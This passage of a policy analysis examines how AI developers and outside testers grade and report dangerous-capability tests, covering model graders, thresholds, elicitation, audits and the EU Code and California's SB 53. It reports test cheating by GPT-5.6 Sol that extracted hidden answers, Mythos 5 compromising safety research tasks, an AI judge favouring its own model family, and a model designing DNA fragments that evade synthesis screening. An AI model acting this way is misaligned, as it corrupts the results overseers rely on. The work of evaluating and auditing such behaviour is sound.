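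Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reporting was becoming more detailed. On biology graders, OpenAI has since gone the other way.

### Tests without human scores

Two of STREAM's criteria on missing baselines go back to a complaint that Righetti, one of its authors, made a year earlier. His 2024 paper, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, examined the card for o1-preview (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI had concluded that the model could help experts plan an attack but couldn't give novices meaningful help, because novices would still lack laboratory skills. It supported this conclusion with three multiple-choice tests.

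Righetti asked whether each test is clearly easier than helping a novice in a real laboratory, and whether the model clearly fails it. OpenAI's conclusion follows only if both answers are yes.

On ProtocolQA, the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. The benchmark's designers had reported about 79% for human experts with access to Google, so the model had not failed the test, but OpenAI left the human figure out of its card. On the tacit-knowledge test, a near-final version scored 69.1%, and OpenAI gave no human score. Righetti pointed out that difficult multiple-choice tests often have faulty answer keys. In a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had an uncontroversially correct answer. If the tacit-knowledge test had similar faults, a score of 69% could already match that of experts.

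The model scored clearly below experts only on the DNA cloning test, where it got 39.4%, about halfway between guessing (20%) and experts (60%). But this test may be harder than some of the laboratory work an attacker would need to do, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice. Righetti also noticed that four of OpenAI's five reported results on this test were exactly 39.4%, and wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement.

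Righetti brings up grading in a footnote. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o raised novices' scores on long-form threat questions from 20–30% to 50–70%. A month later it reported a score of about 0% for GPT-4o working alone. Righetti couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the questions or the scoring in between, or whether having a person work with the model makes that much difference. Refusals could also explain the gap, since they were why the released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 on questions of this kind. A sentence about the grader in each card would have shown whether the scoring had changed.

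In a reply to Righetti, BioLP-Bench's author pointed out a related discrepancy and said that nobody knew the reason for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored similarly on ProtocolQA, at 48% and 53%, but on BioLP-Bench, the protocol test that Meta later used, Claude scored 7.1% and GPT-4o scored 17%. The tests may measure different skills. But Meta describes BioLP-Bench as model graded, while ProtocolQA was multiple choice at the time, so a grader that prefers one model's style could also explain the gap.

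OpenAI has largely answered the complaint about human scores, since its two free-response tests now have thresholds based on scientists' results. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer repeat Righetti's exercise. In 2024, anyone with the benchmark's paper could compare o1-preview's 81% with the experts' 79%, because an answer key determined both scores. Now, a reader who compares Astra's 41% with the scientists' 54% has to assume that the same grader marked both.

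Righetti described the general problem in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). A model that fails a hazard test is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, so developers keep replacing tests with harder ones once their models pass them. Readers therefore learn most from a failing score, but an overly strict grader can produce one by mistake.

### Thresholds that don't explain the decision

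Even with human scores, a reader may not be able to tell why a developer reached its conclusion. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) looked for that reasoning in the cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found very little.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them in its High category. Yet o3 matched or beat the experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said that the fourth was nearing saturation. It didn't explain what kept the model below High. Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming for Gemini 2.5 Pro but published only six multiple-choice scores. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 with lighter safeguards than Opus 4 and repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but being less capable than Opus 4 doesn't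 show that it was safe.

Stein-Perlman found the same gap in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, solved 70% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI judged that its models didn't succeed often enough to be dangerous, but didn't say what success rate would be dangerous. For a set of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, which had already passed two of them. Software can check whether a model captured a flag, so a better grader wouldn't have helped here.

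Some published thresholds made the results harder to interpret. Epoch AI tried to interpret a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, some with Opus 4's help and some with only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the rubric. Stein-Perlman called the threshold absurd. For the later Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic used a ratio of two, which was attainable.

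One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high thresholds are defensible because a real weapons project would require a model to remember things over a long project and learn as it goes, and the tests require neither. On this view, a model could pass every test and still be of little use. This is a reasonable defense of the developers' conclusions but a weaker defense of their cards, because the developers could have made the argument themselves and mostly didn't.

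The developers soon stopped relying on most of these results. Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, but argued that their safeguards would prevent it. Epoch AI had thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking this step with Opus 4, since the evidence couldn't rule out the danger.

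The original complaint also applies at the next threshold up, because developers again depend on evidence that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and OpenAI argues that Astra falls short of Critical in biology. OpenAI now publishes a threshold for each of its Critical-level biology tests, while Anthropic relies more on experts' impressions. Mowshowitz, who reviews most major cards as they come out, objected to Anthropic's approach in his review of the Mythos 5.1 card. He accepts that formal tests stop being useful once models pass them, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly acted responsibly. But he argues that a process built on impressions works only if the developer isn't looking for a reason to release, and he wouldn't trust most other developers with it or base regulation on it.

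Stein-Perlman wanted developers to state what result would change their minds, but a published threshold specifies that result less clearly when an AI model grades the answers. If OpenAI switched to a stricter grader for ProtocolQA without regrading the scientists' answers, the 54% threshold in the card would stay the same but become harder for the tested model to reach.

### Weak attempts to draw out a model's ability

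Stein-Perlman's other main complaint was that developers underestimate their own models. They sometimes withhold tools that a real user would have, or accept a low score when the model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format. The public evidence was too thin for a systematic analysis, so Stein-Perlman offered what the post itself calls cherry-picked examples, several of them from tests of AI research skill:

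- On a set of research engineering tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 out of Sonnet 3.6.
- After Meta published low scores on some cyber tests, other researchers repeated them with better methods. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research skill. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

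Anthropic partly answered the first of these by noting that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't say why, and Stein-Perlman assumed that METR had done a better job. Meta's conclusion that its model wasn't dangerous turned out to be right, although its tests hadn't shown that.

In the Google example, the model's ability stayed the same and only the scoring rule for combining attempts changed. OpenAI and Anthropic still use different rules for this on ExploitBench, though both now disclose them.

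A low score can result from weak prompting or strict grading, and outside readers cannot tell which. Either could explain Mythos 5's drop on a long-form virology task. Developers could help readers distinguish the two by publishing a few harmless answers with their marks.

Testing practices have improved since 2025, at least among the largest developers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with structured efforts that include testing helpful-only models and testing models with supporting software.

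### Grades for whole companies

The Index rates companies rather than individual tests. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts read evidence collected up to 3 June and graded nine companies in six areas. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and the other four companies failed.

This area has six indicators: tests for dangerous abilities, how well testers draw those abilities out, trials with people, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. None specifically covers how answers are graded, so a company could replace an accurate grader with a poor one and still keep its C+.

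The reviewers mainly complained that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its tests and that none had run human trials on the flagship models chosen for the Index. Whether the second complaint holds depends on which models were chosen, since Anthropic had published a trial in April in which people used Mythos Preview. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also publishes only averages of the reviewers' grades, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

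Anthropic described more tests than OpenAI, but not necessarily in more depth, so judgments of detail depend on whether a reader counts tests or looks closely at each one. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's biology and chemistry reporting for Opus 4 as highly detailed, with at least ten tests, and OpenAI's for o3 as moderately detailed. Yet in Reed and colleagues' scoring, the test that met the largest share of criteria was one of OpenAI's.

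The same 2025 comparison found no numerical results in Meta's biology and chemistry reporting for Llama 4, and no hazard tests for xAI's Grok 3. Both companies now publish tables of scores, and xAI puts a human score beside each. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* noted in November 2025 that Anthropic ran no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by June 2026 Anthropic had run its trial with ten chemists.

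*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines whether outsiders could check the card's results. CAISS is the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its researchers compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depend on internal test software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use.

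Simula also objected to how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result, but Simula's researchers thought a reassuring headline obscured it. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and treated the problem as industry-wide. They rated Anthropic above its rivals for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing when test material had leaked into training data, though even in these areas it had stopped publishing some details.

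Mowshowitz comes closest to complaining directly about model graders, though his complaint is about conduct rather than hazardous abilities. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 uses Mythos 5 both to talk to the model and to judge its behavior. He considers this a basic flaw, since an AI judge can miss problems it shares with the model it is judging. Anthropic provides some evidence for this concern by listing a tendency to give better grades to Claude models among the ways Mythos 5.1 is worse than Mythos 5. This also matters for hazard results, because Mythos 5.1 judged its own attacks on ExploitGym.

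### Secrecy, leaked tests and lack of time

Developers have some good reasons to leave things out, and Reed and colleagues suggest several. Test questions may contain dangerous information, and later models may train on published questions, which spoils the test. Details of how testers get the best performance from a model could help attackers or competitors. Developers also sometimes have to finish their tests under severe time pressure before a release.

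Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question per test with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study. One question gives away far less than the whole set, so concerns about secrecy and leakage don't justify withholding every example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to found, had already recommended in March 2025 that public reports of a benchmark include one example question, redacted where necessary. None of the three cards from these companies that spring included one.

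For graders, the most serious leakage concern is the rubric. A model trained on the rubric could learn to mention every item without understanding the procedure, and a grader using the same rubric would give it credit for doing so. This is another reason to keep the full rubric private, but it is not a reason to withhold the grader's name.

Even in 2025, Epoch AI doubted that secrecy explained all the missing detail. It pointed out that developers had left out information that would hardly help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial. It also noted that developers have an incentive to test lightly or report low scores, because a dangerous result brings extra safeguards and delay. This incentive doesn't prove that any developer has done so, but it is a good reason to let outsiders check the grading.

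Lack of time is a better excuse for not checking a grader than for not naming it. Three biologists need a day or two to grade a useful sample of answers, and they can't start until the new model has produced them. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 update and Astra about four weeks apart, so checking the grader for each would have been a burden. But a developer knows which model will do the grading before the test begins, and can name it on the card in one sentence.

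The developers that publish the most give critics the most to criticise, which can discourage disclosure. Righetti acknowledged that his analysis was possible only because OpenAI had published so much, and that other companies' safety claims were much harder to check. Reed and colleagues could score only cards that contained enough information. A developer that describes its grader and includes a disappointing agreement figure will face questions that a competitor avoids by publishing less. Reviewers can reduce that disadvantage by asking the competitor the same questions.

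## Outside testers, auditors and legal duties to report

Outside testers get access that readers of the cards lack, including to unreleased models and versions that don't refuse requests. They mostly use it to run their own tests, which check the model but not the developer's grader. SecureBio, whose biology tests all the leading developers cite, discloses little more about its graders than OpenAI does. Public AI institutes recommend checking model graders against human judgment, but no law or voluntary commitment appears to require developers to do so, or even to name the grader.

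### How SecureBio grades free-response answers

SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. In its report, SecureBio describes four sets of questions. One, World-Class Biology, is the free-response test that Reflection AI also used for Beam. The test's rubric lists points an answer must contain and points it must not contain. This discourages padding, because an answer that mentions everything is likely to include a forbidden point.

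SecureBio doesn't say in the main text who or what applies that rubric. It says a "model-graded rubric" is used to score a task in another test that asks for a protein design plan, but it doesn't name the model or report a comparison with experts. Reflection AI named the three models that graded Beam's answers to the same 96 World-Class Biology questions, so the graders' identity is unlikely to be confidential.

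Without this information, SecureBio's scores are hard to compare over time. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. Excluding the 4.9% of questions that GPT-5.5 refused in April would raise its April score to 56% at most. The remaining difference could come from a retest of the released version, different software around the model, or a new grader.

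SecureBio's results make OpenAI's ProtocolQA scores look odd. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's question sets, one of which covers ordinary molecular biology methods and troubleshooting. Yet the August version of Sol scored ten points below OpenAI's threshold on ProtocolQA, which also covers troubleshooting common lab procedures. The free-response format can't fully explain this, since World-Class Biology uses it too. The comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI's grader is too strict, because SecureBio's experts often answered only some of the questions and the tests differ in other ways. But it is another reason for an expert to read the answers that the grader rejected.

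### SecureBio's part in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra in its own card. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology questions after SecureBio left out refusals. Leaving refusals out of OpenAI's own run gives 60.2%. Software marks this test, so the gap must come from the version of the model, its settings or what each tester counted as a refusal. On a free-response test, differences between graders would add to the gap.

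Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology, six points below GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it set a record on the virology questions. Astra may know less about these rare topics, or its answers may have fit the rubric less well. A change of grader could shift a score by more than six points. In the invented example, a model that deserves 65% would score 67% with the lenient grader and 57% with the strict one. SecureBio probably used the same grader for both models, but this isn't stated in the card.

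In SecureBio's April tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes stated a refusal and then did part of the task anyway. On the protein planning task, it stated a refusal in every run, but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. SecureBio's refusal-adjusted scores exclude all such runs, including those that earned points. Excluding refusals therefore isn't always the cautious choice, because here it removes runs in which the model helped despite refusing. SecureBio handles this better than most of the cards do, by reporting both kinds of score and explaining the difference.

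In a test of evading DNA synthesis screening, the helpful-only version of Astra gave the first response SecureBio had seen receive full credit on both criteria, the quality of the strategy and whether the designed fragments got past screening. SecureBio's experts then raised concerns about the approach's efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether it would be feasible in practice.

The grading may have been accurate, since neither criterion appears to measure practicality. The experts found the problem because they looked beyond the rubric. Astra's average score didn't reveal it either, since it was 0.728, close to the 0.726 for Sol's helpful-only version. A perfect score naturally attracts this kind of scrutiny, which a workable answer that the rubric marked down probably wouldn't get.

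### The AEF-1 standard

SecureBio's testing principles build on AEF-1, a December 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that SecureBio helped write. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent tests, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

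In its principles, SecureBio promises to choose its own methods, control the writing of its public reports and refuse any funding that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio also promises to disclose which tests it ran and the software, tools "and other settings" it used. The list doesn't mention graders, rubrics or checks by experts, though a grader might count as a setting.

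For its private tests, SecureBio withholds solutions and other scoring information from developers. This prevents developers from training models on the rubric, but also from finding mistakes in SecureBio's grading. An independent party could check a sample of the grading and publish its findings, much as STREAM allows with attestations.

SecureBio has financial and working ties to the companies it assesses. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that it licenses tests to several leading developers and has supplied data that helped them remove dangerous biology from their models' training material. It may therefore test models that it helped make safer. SecureBio says it discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest. Readers could rely less on its good faith if they had agreement figures for its graders.

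### What other outside testers check

Irregular, which tested Astra's cyber abilities, largely avoids the problem of grading by AI models. The firm's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes its main test, which sets a "verifiable security objective" on real software or hardware with no planted flaw. Astra met 86 of 226 such objectives, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Irregular doesn't describe a model grader and may not need one for this test.

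Irregular's difficulty ratings look less reliable than its marking. Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had rated hard but only 30% of those rated medium, and Sol also did better on the hard ones. A model can meet a challenge's objective without carrying out a full attack. In one case, Astra took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off a protection that an attacker would normally also have to break.

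The UK AI Security Institute has published more about its grader's mistakes than SecureBio or Irregular have about theirs. For example, it reported that experts lowered the marks on most of the petunia plans they rechecked. The institute doesn't always have much time for such checks before a release. Charnock and colleagues note that it and Apollo Research, another outside tester, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

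METR tests how well models work on their own. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's score depends heavily on how METR detects and counts these attempts.

METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments, without payment. Its current proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers incidents inside the company, whether AI agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These topics don't include the grading of biology tests.

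The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessments that "confirm evaluations or claims", in which an outside party examines how a developer carried out its own tests. The reviewer could check the grading too, by taking a sample of ProtocolQA answers and marks and having biologists grade the answers again.

### What an audit could establish about a grader

Checking a grader requires less sensitive access than many other outside tests. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from querying the model to inspecting and retraining it. To check a grader, an auditor needs the questions, answers, rubric and marks, but not the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The biology material still needs protection, but developers already share such material with outside experts.

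*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system in which independent auditors use non-public information to verify companies' safety claims. It defines four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. The proposal's summary doesn't mention model graders, but the levels suggest how far a check might go.

| Level | What Brundage and colleagues propose | What this could mean for a grader |
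|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and a baseline for all leading developers | The auditor reads the developer's account of its grader and validation |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; a near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The auditor chooses a sample of answers and has experts mark them |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; at the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception | The auditor also confirms that the answers and marks are complete and unaltered |

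The second level would be enough to resolve most of the doubts about ProtocolQA and Anthropic's long-form virology tasks. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of validating the company's chosen methods. Such an auditor could ask experts to judge answers without the rubric, as SecureBio's experts in effect did with Astra's full-credit response.

They also recommend that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Developers might then have to validate a grader again whenever they change the grader, the prompt or the model under test. They now release models so often that they would need a panel of experts on call.

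The contract between a developer and an outside assessor could make this easier or harder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that assessors may not foresee everything they need, that later requests can cause delays, and that the two sides may disagree about whether a request is necessary. Assessors would therefore benefit from asking for the grader's prompt and individual marks at the start.

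Other proposals deal with how to report a test. Staufer and colleagues (2025) proposed "audit cards", on which evaluators would describe their identity, scope, methods, access, safeguards for the integrity of the process, and review arrangements. The grader would fit under methods, although none of the six headings is specifically about grading. "Evaluation cards" are meant to make results from different sources easier to compare, and would need to identify the grader for free-response tests.

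### Official guidance that does mention graders

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes, published a best-practice document titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to validate automated scores "against human judgements on a representative sample", check the grader for bias, and keep "judge logs" that record how the grader assessed each answer.

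The institutes recommend using the same graders and rubrics for all the models in a comparison. Anthropic goes against this advice by having each model judge its own ExploitGym attacks.

One technique they suggest is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human marks to correct a large set of automated ones. In its simplest form, the evaluator calculates the average gap between the human and automated marks on the sample, then adds it to the automated score for the whole test. In the invented example, the strict grader gives 53% to a model that deserves 60%. Experts marking a random sample of the same answers would, on average, score them seven points higher, and adding this gap to 53% gives the true score. With 100 human-marked answers, the correction has a standard error of about three points.

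The guidance is voluntary. It doesn't cover tests in which models act as agents, though the institutes say many of the same practices apply.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign must write a report for each model documenting their risk analysis, safeguards and any external evaluations.

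The institutes summarise Appendix 3 as requiring model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". A test has internal validity if its result reflects what the test was designed to measure and not a flaw in the method, such as a biased grader. To reproduce a model-graded score, another tester would need to know which grader was used, its version and its prompt. A developer could hardly meet these requirements for a free-response test without documenting and checking the grader, but the Code doesn't appear to state this as a separate duty.

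The Code is more specific about drawing out a model's full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring developers to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", with examples including extra tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. A developer could do all of this and still understate the model's ability by using a strict grader.

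A regulator might be able to argue that the Code's general requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations obliges developers to validate their graders. The Future Society's *Determining State of the Art AI Risk Management* defines "state of the art" as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology" and says that outside experts, not the developer, should determine what meets it. Researchers at RAND and the UK institute have compared their graders with experts, and the international network now recommends such comparisons. A regulator could therefore argue that an unchecked grader falls short of the state of the art, though a developer could reply that few of its competitors do better.

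The Code also calls for independent external evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators could satisfy this requirement with their own tests and never look at the developer's grading.

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information, so the Commission could ask which model graded a test even if the public card omits this. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft rule that would also give Commission evaluators every level of access that a developer gives its employees. Some of those employees can presumably see the grader's prompts and marks.

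### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. It must include "summaries" of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Because the law requires only summaries and doesn't mention model graders, a score with a brief description of the hazard test would probably suffice. The law encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but doesn't require them.

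A developer that redacts information must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements don't help readers if the developer never included anything about the grader, because then there is nothing to redact.

SB 53 could still create a duty indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they incorporate national and international standards and accepted best practices. If a developer promised in its framework to validate its graders, the law would require it to do so.

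The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might break this rule if it knew its grader was far too strict and still presented a low score as evidence of safety. A developer that had never checked its grader could more easily claim good faith, which gives developers a small incentive not to check. But a court might decide that relying on an unchecked grader for such an important claim wasn't reasonable.

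According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. Those audits would have tested whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so they would have covered graders only if the protocols did. The enacted law instead requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may catch only fairly egregious violations.

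### The White House deadlines

Outside audits may come sooner through a voluntary agreement. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline specifically concerns model graders. Because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, each company's contract with its auditor may at first determine whether anyone rechecks a sample of graded answers.
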